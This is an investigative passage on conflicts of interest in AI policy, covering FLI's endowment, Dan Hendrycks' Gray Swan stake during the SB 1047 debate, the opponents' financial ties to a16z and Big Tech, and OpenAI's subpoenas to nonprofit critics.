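According to Buterin, FLI said it changed direction because the arrival of more general AI had altered the situation since 2021 and someone had to counter the AI companies' lobbying money. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, and Tegmark make a similar case in the introduction to the annual report, where they call voluntary commitments by companies inadequate and write that profit leads companies to cut corners on safety. This is a reasonable argument for political work in general, but it doesn't address Buterin's worry that a successful campaign could produce bad rules.

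FLI's accounts partly support his claim that it has moved toward campaigning. An earlier version of its *Finances* page gives percentages for 2024, and the current version gives amounts for 2025.

| Category | 2024 (approximate) | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grants | $8.3M (49%) | $26.7M (58%) |
| Personnel | $3.4M (20%) | $5.0M (11%) |
| Contract and professional fees | $2.2M (13%) | $6.5M (14%) |
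| Media and outreach | $1.9M (11%) | $5.8M (13%) |
| Events and travel | $0.9M (5%) | $1.7M (4%) |
| Office and other | $0.3M (2%) | $0.5M (1%) |

Spending on media and outreach tripled, but grants did too, so media's share hardly changed. The categories are also a rough guide, because a grant can pay for campaigning, as when FLI gave the think tank The Future Society $120,000 for advocacy on the EU's AI Act. FLI has also funded parts of the plan that Buterin liked, including nuclear war research and a $3.25 million grant for truth-finding tools. He seems right that campaigning has grown, though FLI hasn't abandoned the rest of the plan.

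### Whether the gift creates a conflict of interest

The usual worry that a group depends on its donor for the next grant hardly applies to FLI and Buterin. FLI describes his gift as unconditional and says he has no formal or informal role in its decisions. His complaint on X is good evidence for this, since a donor who could direct FLI would have had little need to complain publicly.

The selection effect is also weaker than usual, because nobody decided that FLI's views deserved a gift this large. Buterin chose FLI because he liked its plan, but he thought he was giving it $10–25 million. It received about half a billion dollars, at least 20 times as much, because the coins sold far better than he expected.

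FLI has more ordinary conflicts of interest among its own leaders. ProPublica's summary of the 2020 filing shows no pay for Tegmark or Aguirre, but in 2022 they received $466,421 and $391,144 respectively. Both men therefore have a personal interest in keeping FLI going, though the salaries are unlikely to have created their views, since they had been on its board since 2014. Aguirre also sits on the boards of seven other nonprofits, including Lightcone and Wise Ancestors, a biodiversity group to which FLI has given $169,000. Recusing himself from FLI's decisions about such grants would address that kind of conflict.

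Jaan Tallinn is a director of FLI, has donated to it and has invested in Anthropic. In late 2023 he said he would focus on regulation and perhaps on hiring lobbyists. FLI's earlier finance page named him as the one exception to its rule that donors do not influence its positions. The current page adds that he is one of five directors and that the same conflict-of-interest policy applies to all of them. His Anthropic shares give him a personal financial stake, but a pause in advanced AI research would probably reduce their value.

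The larger problem with the endowment is accountability. A charity that has to raise its budget from donors each year must keep persuading them, because they can stop giving if they dislike what it does. FLI raised $85,000 from individual and new donors in 2024, about 0.5% of what it spent. It could have lost all of them and carried on as before, and Buterin can't withdraw the money he gave.

The remaining checks on FLI are the law, the press and its own board. FLI's 2024 filing lists the same five directors as its 2014 filing. Lightcone provides little outside oversight, because Tegmark leads it and Aguirre sits on its board. Its president and treasurer are also from the same family, according to Siviq, a site that compiles nonprofit filings.

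Its endowment lets FLI criticize any AI company without risking its budget, and support a researcher who has fallen out with Coefficient Giving. But FLI can also persist with a mistaken strategy for longer than a charity that has to raise money.

FLI may not be able to operate indefinitely without persuading new donors. Kindora's profile appears to put Lightcone's assets at $174.4 million, which would cover less than four years of grants to FLI at the 2025 rate. How much longer FLI could continue depends on its investments and on the size of the donor-advised fund, which FLI has not published on its finance pages.

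## Dan Hendrycks' stake in Gray Swan during the SB 1047 fight

Critics accused Dan Hendrycks of promoting SB 1047, the California bill on the largest AI models, while owning part of a company that could gain from it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy. Its lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, co-sponsored the bill. The company was Gray Swan, an AI security business he had co-founded, which launched publicly in July 2024 while the bill was before the state Assembly.

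### The charge

Pirate Wires (2024), an outlet that covers technology and politics, published the accusation on 19 July. Another copy of the article, *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA’s AI Bill* (Gorrell, 2024), is dated 19 June, but this must be a mistake, because the text cites testimony that Hendrycks gave on 2 July. It also says Gray Swan launched "on Tuesday", which was 16 July. Hendrycks was answering the same accusation online on 17 July, so other people had raised it before Pirate Wires did.

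According to Pirate Wires, State Senator Scott Wiener contacted the center about regulating AI, and the center then set up the Action Fund. Wiener asked the fund to co-sponsor his bill, and the fund wrote it "in all but name". The bill would require AI companies to have their models tested and audited. Gray Swan sold tools for this, so its co-founder Hendrycks could profit from a market he had helped create, and perhaps set its standards too.

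The claim about who wrote the bill is too strong. Nathan Calvin, the fund's senior policy counsel, said on a podcast that it gave technical advice and that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. The bill also had two other co-sponsors, the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. According to Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, Economic Security California Action came up with the bill's public computing cluster. Still, Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, credits Hendrycks with a big role in the drafting, and he explained the bill online and testified for it. That involvement is enough to make the accusation worth taking seriously.

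### What the bill required

SB 1047 applied to "covered models", which until 2027 meant models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, and some models fine-tuned from them. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis of the bill, estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of that computing power.

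The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) separated testing from auditing. It required a developer to write a safety protocol that included a procedure for testing whether its model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. Before release, the developer had to assess the model and record the tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. An outside auditor would then check each year whether the developer had met its obligations.

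These rules changed several times. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) describes the March version, and Plural's legislative tracker, *Scott Wiener*, summarizes the July version. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) has the August text.

| Version | Testing | Outside audits |
| --- | --- | --- |
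| 20 March | Required after training, unless the developer could rule out dangerous capabilities beforehand | Audits "as appropriate"; the state would accredit third parties to certify good practice |
| 5 June | Developers could still exempt a model by certifying it harmless | Accreditation of auditors "optional" |
| 20 June | No exemption; every covered model needs a risk assessment before release | From 2028, a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before release |
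| 3 July | Written safety protocol; no release if the risk is unreasonable | From 2028, a yearly independent audit of compliance |
| 22 August and final | Written testing procedure and repeatable tests | From 2026, a yearly independent audit of compliance |

When Pirate Wires made its accusation, the July version of SB 1047 was current, and mandatory audits were more than three years away. Pirate Wires had to correct an early statement that a new state agency could designate the auditors. The statement was close to the June plan, but the summary of the July version does not mention accreditation.

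The most commercially important change came in June, when amendments made audits compulsory and ended the exemption from testing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection presented both amendments as its own. The committee was in touch with the sponsors, so the Action Fund may have suggested or supported them, but there is no evidence that Hendrycks asked for compulsory audits. In August Wiener dropped the new agency and a perjury penalty, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024), and some people thought these changes weakened the bill. But the start date for audits moved two years earlier. By then Hendrycks had announced that he would give up his stake.

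### How the stake could have gained value

The most obvious way Gray Swan could have profited from the bill was by becoming an auditor and charging developers for the yearly check, and this is the one Hendrycks addressed. He wrote that the audits were the kind the accounting firm PwC does ("did you actually do the stuff you said you did") and were not meant to judge whether the testing was good enough. He added that Gray Swan had no intention or plan to offer them.

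The final text mostly supports his description. Under it, the auditor would assess the developer's steps to comply and its internal controls, and the developer's safety protocols had to be specific enough for a third party to see whether the developer had followed them. But the developer also had to take "reasonable care" in testing, and an auditor checking compliance with that duty might well have had to judge whether the tests were adequate.

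Pirate Wires made a better argument about Gray Swan's tools. An accounting firm can audit a testing program only if somebody has run the tests. Gray Swan's first two products were Shade, which tests AI models for weaknesses, and Cygnet, a language model designed to resist misuse. A developer could buy Shade to meet its testing duties and hire a different firm for the audit, which Hendrycks' answer about audits does not rule out.

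Gray Swan also had a contract worth about £129,000 with the British government for "robust safeguards and offensive cyber capability measurement". SB 1047 would have required developers to test for harms including large cyberattacks, so Gray Swan was already selling at least one service that the bill might have made more valuable.

It is much less clear that Gray Swan would have gained much. No version of the bill required developers to buy their tests. They could have used their own staff, free software or one of Gray Swan's competitors. The Assembly committee also thought the required risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. If so, developers would have spent much of the money on tests even without the bill.

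The figures in this example are invented to show how much a stake in Gray Swan could gain from the bill. If the bill led five developers to each spend an extra $1 million a year on outside testing, and Gray Swan won a fifth of that spending, its revenue would rise by $1 million a year. If investors valued the company at ten times its revenue, it would be worth $10 million more, and a 20% stake would gain $2 million in value. The stake would gain nothing if there were three developers and they did all the extra testing themselves. With ten developers each spending an extra $5 million a year, and the other assumptions unchanged, it would gain $20 million.

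Pirate Wires finally suggested that Gray Swan might gain power over the whole industry by setting the standards for safe AI. This had some basis in March, when the bill told developers to follow practices generally recognized by experts in universities or the nonprofit sector, who could have included Hendrycks and his colleagues at the center. That wording was gone by June, and the final text only required developers to "consider" industry best practices and guidance from reputable standard-setting bodies. The bill would have done little to make Shade an industry standard, though Shade might have become one anyway.

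The stake was still a conflict of interest, because Hendrycks owned it personally and it could plausibly have gained value if the legislature took his advice. Any financial gain to him from the bill would have been less direct than the gain to an auditing firm's owner. It would have been much more direct than any gain to Open Philanthropy from AI licensing, which would have come through Dustin Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic.

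### The reply and the divestment

On 25 July, nine days after its launch, Gray Swan published a statement that took no position on SB 1047 (Gray Swan, 2024). The company said that it was not, and would not become, an AI compliance auditing company, and that it would not design its products to meet the bill's auditing requirements. It also said that its business model did not depend on the bill, because it wanted to sell to AI developers of every size.

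Gray Swan's point about its business model is convincing. Most potential customers would never train a covered model, and the British contract shows that the company could find work without a law like SB 1047. Its claim that Gray Swan and the bill dealt with "very different aspects" of AI safety is weaker, because both involved testing for cyberattacks. Like Hendrycks, the company answered the accusation about audits but did not directly address the one about testing tools.

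The statement then said that Hendrycks would divest his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict". He would stay on as an adviser, without pay or equity. Hendrycks made the same announcement on X, according to Goldman.

The statement does not include the size of the stake or what became of the shares. Alexander, who supported the bill, wrote that Hendrycks "gave away" around $20 million in AI company equity. That is one writer's estimate, and his post relied on anonymous sources who also supported the bill. Any price for shares in a newly launched startup is largely a guess about its future. There is decent evidence that Hendrycks did divest, though. When he took another advisory post in November 2024, he said he had no equity in that company "as with other advisory roles".

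### Good faith and late disclosure

Alexander thinks the episode shows that Hendrycks is incorruptible, and that "trolls" had invented the conflict to discredit his lobbying. The divestment is good evidence about his motives. Someone who supported SB 1047 to enrich himself would have wanted to keep the shares, even at the risk of a few bad headlines or a smaller part in the campaign. Hendrycks gave them up, and his center remained one of the bill's sponsors. His views on AI risk also predate the launch. In May 2023 the center published its statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which more than 500 academics and industry leaders signed, according to TIME.

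A more cynical explanation, which is probably also true, is that Hendrycks was protecting his reputation and the bill, which the stake had put at risk. But that would mean he valued both more than the shares, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he was motivated by money.

Critics read Hendrycks' divestment as an admission, arguing that he would not have needed to divest if there had been no conflict. This seems unfair as a general rule, since experts have less reason to divest if doing so will be treated as proof of guilt. But the divestment does weigh against Alexander's claim that there was never a conflict at all. Alexander's own $20 million figure also weakens that claim, because the larger the stake was, the more a legislator would have wanted to know about it.

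Critics have a stronger case about timing. Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February, and Hendrycks posted a detailed defense of it soon afterwards. In early June, Semafor's *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* (2024) described him as one of the bill's chief backers and reported his post at Elon Musk's xAI and Moskovitz's donations to the center, but did not mention Gray Swan. Hendrycks testified to the Assembly Judiciary Committee on 2 July, two weeks before Gray Swan came out of stealth.

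Startups often stay in stealth for ordinary commercial reasons, and Pirate Wires did not show that Hendrycks had kept the stake from Wiener or the committee. He may have told them privately. But he should have told the public before he testified that he owned part of an AI security company, which he could have done without revealing anything about its products. His late disclosure does not conflict with the evidence that he acted in good faith.

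The delay probably did little harm to the legislature's decision. The full Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 on 28 August, about six weeks after the stake became public, and the Senate approved the final version by 29 to 9 the next day. Legislators who cared about the stake had time to consider it, and they knew by then that Hendrycks was giving it up. Some of the bill's opponents also had investments in AI companies.

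The bill would have barred members of the board overseeing its regulations from holding a financial interest in any entity the board regulated. This conflict-of-interest rule would not have applied to Hendrycks as an advocate, and there was no similar rule for the sponsors who helped write the bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. He said that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could create a false sense of security while smaller ones became just as dangerous. That reason is unrelated to Gray Swan, and there is no sign that the dispute influenced him.

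California's next law on advanced AI, SB 53, left out yearly third-party audits, according to the law firm ZwillGen. But the market that Hendrycks' critics predicted is starting to appear under other laws. An Illinois law will require large AI developers to have a yearly independent audit from 2028, according to DLA Piper (2026). The auditor will check whether they have complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks, which is close to the PwC-style audit that Hendrycks described. In September 2026, Newsom signed two bills on standards for third-party audits and independent assessments of AI, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). If these laws increase demand for Gray Swan's products, Hendrycks will not profit from the shares he gave up.

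### xAI, Scale AI and later roles

Hendrycks has advised xAI on safety since Musk launched it in 2023. According to TIME, he took a salary of $1 a year and no equity to avoid a conflict of interest. This makes his handling of Gray Swan harder to understand, because he had avoided the same problem a year earlier at a far more valuable company.

In November 2024 he also became an adviser to Scale AI, which labels training data for other companies' models and was then valued at $14 billion. He told Goldman that Scale would pay him $12 a year, compared with his $1 salary at xAI, and that he had no equity.

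| Company | Pay | Equity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| xAI, from 2023 | $1 a year | None |
| Gray Swan, before 25 July 2024 | Not reported | Stake of undisclosed size |
| Gray Swan, after the divestment | None | None |
| Scale AI, from November 2024 | $12 a year | None |

These terms remove almost all of the financial stake, so the advisory posts would not count as a conflict under the IPCC's rule. They still could under the broader medical definition, because an adviser may want the company to do well because he likes the people there, or go easy on it in public to keep his access. The same applies to Hendrycks' unpaid work for Gray Swan.

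Hendrycks' work with Scale began before he took the post there. He said that he and the company had been working together for the past year on research and on evaluating the safety and abilities of AI models, a period that included the whole campaign for SB 1047. A law requiring more tests could have benefited Scale, much as it could have benefited Gray Swan, although Hendrycks had no shares in Scale.

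Whether someone with these posts counts as an outside expert is also debatable. Hendrycks' main job is at a nonprofit, and the dollar a year he gets from xAI doesn't make him an employee in any ordinary sense. But SB 1047 was meant to regulate companies like xAI if they trained large enough models. Legislators who hear from him should probably treat him as financially independent of xAI, but somewhat less independent of the company in other respects.

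The limited evidence suggests that Hendrycks did not change his advice to suit xAI. Before he joined, his center's newsletter had warned that a new AI company from Musk would increase competition and leave less time for safety. He told TIME after joining that the warning still applied. He may even have influenced the company, since xAI supported SB 1047 while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Alexander guesses that Hendrycks deserves much of the credit for Musk's endorsement, but Musk had been worried about AI for years.

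Hendrycks kept his main positions after the Gray Swan dispute. SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a conference profile, shows that he was still running the center and advising xAI on the same terms in April 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Dan Hendrycks, Author at TechPolicy.Press*, a copy of an author biography made in May 2026, also lists him as the center's executive director, though such biographies are often out of date.

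## The financial interests of SB 1047's opponents

On 6 August 2024, twelve days after Dan Hendrycks announced that he would give up his stake in Gray Swan, Fortune published an article by the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li attacking SB 1047. Li is best known for ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images that helped start the current AI boom, and journalists often call her the "godmother of AI". She had founded World Labs, a startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the venture capital firm that led the public campaign against the bill. Neither her article nor its author note mentioned this.

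### Li and World Labs

World Labs builds AI models that generate and reason about three-dimensional scenes. In *What's In a World?*, which announced a16z's investment, Casado and Wang (2024) wrote that Li had approached the firm the year before and had advised it on AI "many times in the past". The press reported the investment well before Li's article appeared. Goldman (2024), in *The ‘godmother’ of AI is getting into the startup game*, relayed a Reuters report in May, and SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li reportedly raises $100M for new spatial intelligence startup* (2024) added details from the Financial Times in July. Bloomberg (2024) covered the official launch.

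| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2023 | Li approaches a16z about the company |
| 6 May 2024 | Fortune reports that a16z and Radical Ventures, where Li is a scientific partner, have invested |
| 17 July | World Labs has reportedly raised about $100M at a valuation above $1B |
| 2 August | a16z sends State Senator Scott Wiener a letter against SB 1047 |
| 6 August | Fortune publishes Li's article |
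| 13 September | World Labs launches with $230M, in a round led by a16z, NEA and Radical Ventures |

Li was therefore not hiding the company, and Fortune's editors could have found a16z's investment in their own archive. But few readers of an opinion piece look up its author's investors. The article failed to tell its readers about Li's financial interest, which would have taken only one sentence.

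The bill would probably have had little direct effect on World Labs at first. Training a single covered model would have cost more than $100 million, at least 43% of the $230 million World Labs had raised. The company later raised another $1 billion, again partly from a16z, according to The Decoder's *Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raises one billion dollars for "spatial intelligence"*, so it could have become a covered developer. A founder who expects her company to grow has some reason to oppose costs that only large developers would face.

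Li's dependence on a16z was probably the more important interest. Martin Casado, one of the firm's most outspoken critics of the bill, was working part-time in World Labs' offices by the time of the launch. She would have risked a valuable relationship by publicly supporting a bill he was trying to defeat. This is a conflict of interest under the medical definition.

There is some evidence that a16z's funding did not affect what Li wrote. In spring 2024 she had asked President Biden for a "moonshot investment" in computing power and data for public research, and her article argued that SB 1047 would hurt universities for similar reasons. But she had known a16z's investors for nearly two decades, which makes it harder to tell from her earlier opinions whether the firm influenced her views or chose to fund someone who already held them.

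Having a stake in World Labs did not necessarily mean opposing the bill, either. According to Hemmadi (2024), in *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raises US$230M*, the company's backers included Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner who endorsed SB 1047. He did not run the company, though, so he had less to lose by annoying its other investors.

### Ng, LeCun and company money in universities

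Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs the startup investor AI Fund, had joined Amazon's board in April 2024. He told Fortune (2024) that some proposals for AI regulation were sensible but SB 1047 was not. The bill could have affected Amazon both as a developer of AI models and as an operator of large computing clusters, which would have had to check the identity of customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. AI Fund's interest was less direct, because its startups were unlikely to train a $100 million model but could benefit from free models released by larger companies.

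Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, endorsed Ng's argument on 12 July in a post reproduced by Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*. LeCun wrote that the bill would "essentially kill open source AI". Meta was the largest American company giving away advanced models, which it called Llama, and it was likely to train one that fell under the bill. By a16z's figures, the biggest Llama model had used more than 3 × 10^25 computing operations, and the computing used for training was growing 4.1-fold a year. A successor one year later would use about

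3 × 10^25 × 4.1 = 1.2 × 10^26,

which is above the bill's threshold of 10^26.

LeCun's employer thus had more at stake in SB 1047 than Li's startup did. But Hetzner introduced LeCun as a Meta executive, so readers could discount his opposition to a law on large AI models accordingly. Ng's seat on Amazon's board was also public, although a reader who knew him mainly as a Stanford teacher could easily have missed it.

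A university title is less informative about someone's financial interests than a company title. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compared technology companies' funding of academic research with the tobacco industry's. It examined computer science faculty at four leading universities, including Stanford, and found that most of those whose funding could be traced had received money from large technology companies. The sample is small, elite and now old, so it can't establish how common such funding is today. It does suggest that being a Stanford professor did not guarantee independence from the industry, even for professors who had not founded a company.

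In spring 2024, Li told the Washington Post that industry develops technology for profit while public-sector AI aims to create public goods, and Goldman repeated her remarks. In August, Li wrote as a member of the public sector, though she also belonged to industry.

### Andreessen Horowitz's campaign

In its letter to Wiener, a16z (2024) disclosed that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI developers and that several of its startups had received well over $100 million from investors to pay for training. Those startups were potential covered developers. According to the letter, the bill as it then stood let the attorney general seek a penalty of 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model with $100 million in computing costs, the penalties would be $10 million and then $30 million.

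The firm set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. *Lies and deception*, a fiercely critical article that Lovely co-wrote during the fight, says the firm also hired one of Governor Gavin Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist and encouraged senior politicians to criticize the bill. In an interview published by a16z, its partner Anjney Midha said that the bill had "blindsided" founders and investors. Wiener had released an outline and asked for comments in September 2023, which gave them some months of warning.

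Public opinion seems to have favored SB 1047. Opponents published a poll with heavily slanted wording, according to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten. People from both sides then worked out a fairer question together, and Californians supported the bill by 62% to 25%.

After the veto, Casado told Fortune that he was tired of venture capitalists leading the conversation about regulation (Brice, 2024, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*). His firm later became a major donor to the industry's super PACs.

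### Which objections the text supported

In July, Wiener (2024) answered a16z and the startup accelerator Y Combinator in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, accusing both of misleading founders. The bill supports some of the claims but not others.

| Claim | Made by | What the bill provided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse | Y Combinator | Perjury required a knowingly false statement |
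| Developers must prove that a model "can't possibly" be used for harm | a16z | "Reasonable assurance", later "reasonable care" |
| A "kill switch" would devastate open-source software | Li | A shutdown duty for models the developer still controlled, according to Wiener |
| Startups would fall under the bill | a16z | Only if they trained or heavily fine-tuned the most expensive models |
| The original developer would be liable for misuse | Li | Only for "critical harm", and only if the developer had neglected its duties |

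Y Combinator's claim that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee a misuse was false, because an honest failure to foresee one would not have been perjury. In its August letter, a16z argued more narrowly that officers would have to certify vague judgments about future risks under penalty of perjury, and that their lawyers would respond by listing every conceivable danger. This was a reasonable complaint about a badly designed certificate, but it became irrelevant once Wiener dropped the perjury penalty.

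The "can't possibly" claim was also wrong. According to Lovely, the bill's text at the time stated that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The firm quoted that phrase in its letter to Wiener, but only to complain that it was vague.

a16z was partly right about startups. The July version of the bill covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, however little the fine-tuning cost. A later amendment added a $10 million minimum, which the Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes as a response to the open-source community's concerns. But a16z also wrote, mistakenly, that at least three existing models exceeded the fine-tuning threshold. It listed Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4, which had used that much computing in their original training, not in fine-tuning. The threshold for original training was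 higher, and Wiener had already pointed out that no publicly released model reached it.

Li's claim about the kill switch was her most misleading. She wrote that developers would hesitate to build on programs that someone might delete, which suggests that a company could erase its model from other people's computers. Wiener had replied to the same claim a month earlier, saying that he had amended the bill to make "crystal clear" that the shutdown duty ended once a model left the developer's possession. But a16z's lawyers argued that the exemption in the July text applied to modified copies and not to the original model, so there was arguably a gap in the drafting. According to the Carnegie Endowment, amendments limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer".

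The opponents' best objection, which doesn't depend on any misreading of the bill, is that its duty of reasonable care would be harder to meet for open models. If a criminal stripped the safeguards from a model that a company had given away and used it for a cyberattack that caused $500 million in damage, the attorney general could ask whether the company had taken reasonable care before the release. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for suspicious users and cut them off, but one that has given its model away can't. A cautious company might therefore stop releasing open models, and students and small firms would lose access even though the bill placed no duties on them.

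Wiener answered that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer, whereas his bill let only the attorney general sue, and only after a developer had skipped its safety duties and a catastrophe had followed. This is persuasive about ordinary harms, but it doesn't fully answer a16z's argument that contracts often block negligence claims over software and that the bill's penalties were new. The weight of the objection depends on how dangerous an advanced open model could be. Someone who thinks such a model could help kill thousands of people may see fewer releases as the purpose of the law.

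Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) argued that industry insiders disliked liability but could not say so, and made other arguments instead. That seems unfair to at least Li and a16z, since liability was the first objection in Li's article and had its own section in a16z's letter.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed Li's article in an open letter without discussing her finances, and assumed that she had written in good faith. He made some of the same points about the bill's text and added that companies able to spend $100 million on training were not exactly "little tech". Readers can check these points against the bill, and their merit does not depend on Li's connection to World Labs.

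### How the article reached Congress

Most politicians cited Li's article as the opinion of an authority, not as a set of claims to check. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, sent Wiener a letter with her own objections on 7 August, the day after the article appeared (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Later that month, eight members of Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill. Nancy Pelosi, who also opposed it, described Li as "viewed as California's top AI academic and researcher" in a statement quoted by Astral Codex Ten. According to Lovely, OpenAI then cited the politicians' opposition in its own letter against the bill.

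The a16z letter, Li's article and Lofgren's letter came within six days of each other, but this is poor evidence that a16z coordinated them. The Assembly was due to vote that month, so anyone with an opinion on the bill had a reason to publish it in early August. Repetition is easier to establish than coordination. A politician who cited Li after hearing from a16z may have thought she had two separate sources, when a16z had invested in Li's company.

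The omission in Fortune mattered because members of Congress who were relying on Li's independence needed to know about a16z's investment more than a specialist such as Marcus did.

Supporters of SB 1047 also made weaker insinuations. Alexander wondered whether Pelosi's investments in AI companies had affected her position, a theory he called conspiratorial. He also pointed to Ron Conway, an investor who gave $200,000 to help Newsom survive a 2021 recall and had apparently lobbied against the bill. The donation would explain why Newsom took Conway's calls, but Alexander admitted he did not fully understand why Conway opposed the bill, since Conway's AI investments were no larger than many other people's.

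### The veto and the expert group

On the day of his veto in September 2024, Newsom announced that a group of researchers led by Li would help develop new safeguards. Fortune (2024) reported that Li had opposed the bill and that her startup had raised $230 million. The group became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Li led it with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

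Li was still running World Labs while she advised the state on how to regulate AI developers. On 4 June 2025, thirteen days before the group's final report, a16z published *Fei-Fei Li* (Li, Casado and Torenberg, 2025), a podcast in which she and Casado discussed the company. Her conflict of interest was more serious than in August 2024 because she now had an official role. Having two co-leaders reduced the problem but did not remove it.

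Still, the final report would have surprised a critic of her appointment. The group recommended a "trust, but verify" approach and warned that evidence of AI contributing to weapons risks and being difficult to control had grown even since its March draft. Wiener then drew on its recommendations for SB 53, which required large developers to publish their safety protocols, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. His office praised the group warmly, but it had a reason to, since SB 53 was awaiting the signature of the governor who had appointed the group.

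SB 53 also left out much of what Li had objected to. It created no new liability for harms caused by AI systems, and its main duties applied to the largest companies, so it would cost a startup like World Labs little. Her support for the group's findings is decent evidence that a16z's money did not determine her views, but she was not speaking against her own interest.

### Coverage of Li and Hendrycks

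Nobody appears to have counted how often the press mentioned each conflict. Fortune offers a small comparison, since it covered Li repeatedly in 2024.

| Fortune article | How it introduced Li |
| --- | --- |
| 6 May, on her startup | Stanford professor whose new company had a16z as an investor |
| 6 August, her own article | Computer scientist and "Godmother of AI" |
| 26 August, on the bill | Stanford computer scientist and former Google researcher |
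| 29 September, on the veto | Opponent of the bill whose startup had raised $230M |
| 13 November, on Hendrycks | AI pioneer |

Two of the five introductions mentioned Li's company, and only the first, written before she had joined the debate, named a16z. The August description comes from Fortune (2024)'s account of why Pelosi and other members of Congress sided with her. In the November article, Goldman wrote that critics had accused Hendrycks of a conflict of interest over Gray Swan, but listed Li among the bill's opponents without mentioning World Labs, the subject of Goldman's own May article.

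Some of the difference is reasonable. Hendrycks' organization co-sponsored the bill, while Li had written one article against it. The November piece was a profile of Hendrycks, and his divestment had made his stake part of the story. His possible gain from the bill was also easier to explain than an investor's dislike of regulation.

Critics mostly raised the conflicts of people on the other side of the debate. Pirate Wires, which criticized SB 1047, raised Hendrycks's conflict, and Lovely and Alexander, who supported the bill, raised Li's. Unlike Hendrycks, Li kept her stake, and within two months of her article Newsom had put her in charge of advising him on alternatives to the bill.

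## OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics

In August 2025, while California's legislature was debating SB 53, a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin with a subpoena from OpenAI as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Calvin was general counsel of Encode, a nonprofit that had co-sponsored SB 1047, and had previously worked on that bill for Dan Hendrycks' lobbying group. Encode had three full-time employees, according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025). OpenAI wanted to know who funded Encode, among other things, and served similar demands on several other nonprofits that had criticized it.

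### The lawsuit behind the demands

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, was suing to stop it from restructuring into a for-profit company. In December 2024 Encode asked to file an amicus brief, which lets someone outside a case inform the court. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) backed only the part of Musk's request that would have halted the restructuring. The court accepted briefs from Encode and Delaware's attorney general but later refused one from former OpenAI employees, according to *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

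OpenAI (2025) filed counterclaims in April, accusing Musk of a harassment campaign that included a sham offer to buy the company. In August the judge ruled that Musk had to face the counterclaims (Malay Mail, 2025). Musk had talked to Mark Zuckerberg about financing the $97.4 billion offer, but neither Zuckerberg nor Meta took part, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Tried to Enlist Zuckerberg to Help Finance OpenAI Bid* (2025).

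If Musk had secretly paid a nonprofit to attack OpenAI, that would have been good evidence for the harassment claim. OpenAI therefore had a legitimate reason to ask about him, and at least some reason to ask about Meta.

### Who received subpoenas

Michael Page, a former litigator and OpenAI employee, listed four of the groups and the campaigns they had joined. In *OpenAI #15*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced Page's list and the main statements from both sides.

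| Recipient | Date served | Part in opposing the restructuring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encode and Calvin | Early August 2025 | Amicus brief and two open letters |
| The Midas Project and its founder, Tyler Johnston | 19 August 2025 (Johnston) | The OpenAI Files, a 50-page report, and an open letter |
| LASST, a legal advocacy group | Not reported | An open letter |
| Ekō, a campaign group | Not reported | A petition |

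The dates come from Krietzberg (2025), *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*, and Field (2025), *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. Other groups also received subpoenas. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* that NBC News counted at least seven nonprofits. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* also names CANI among the small groups that faced subpoenas and complaints from OpenAI.

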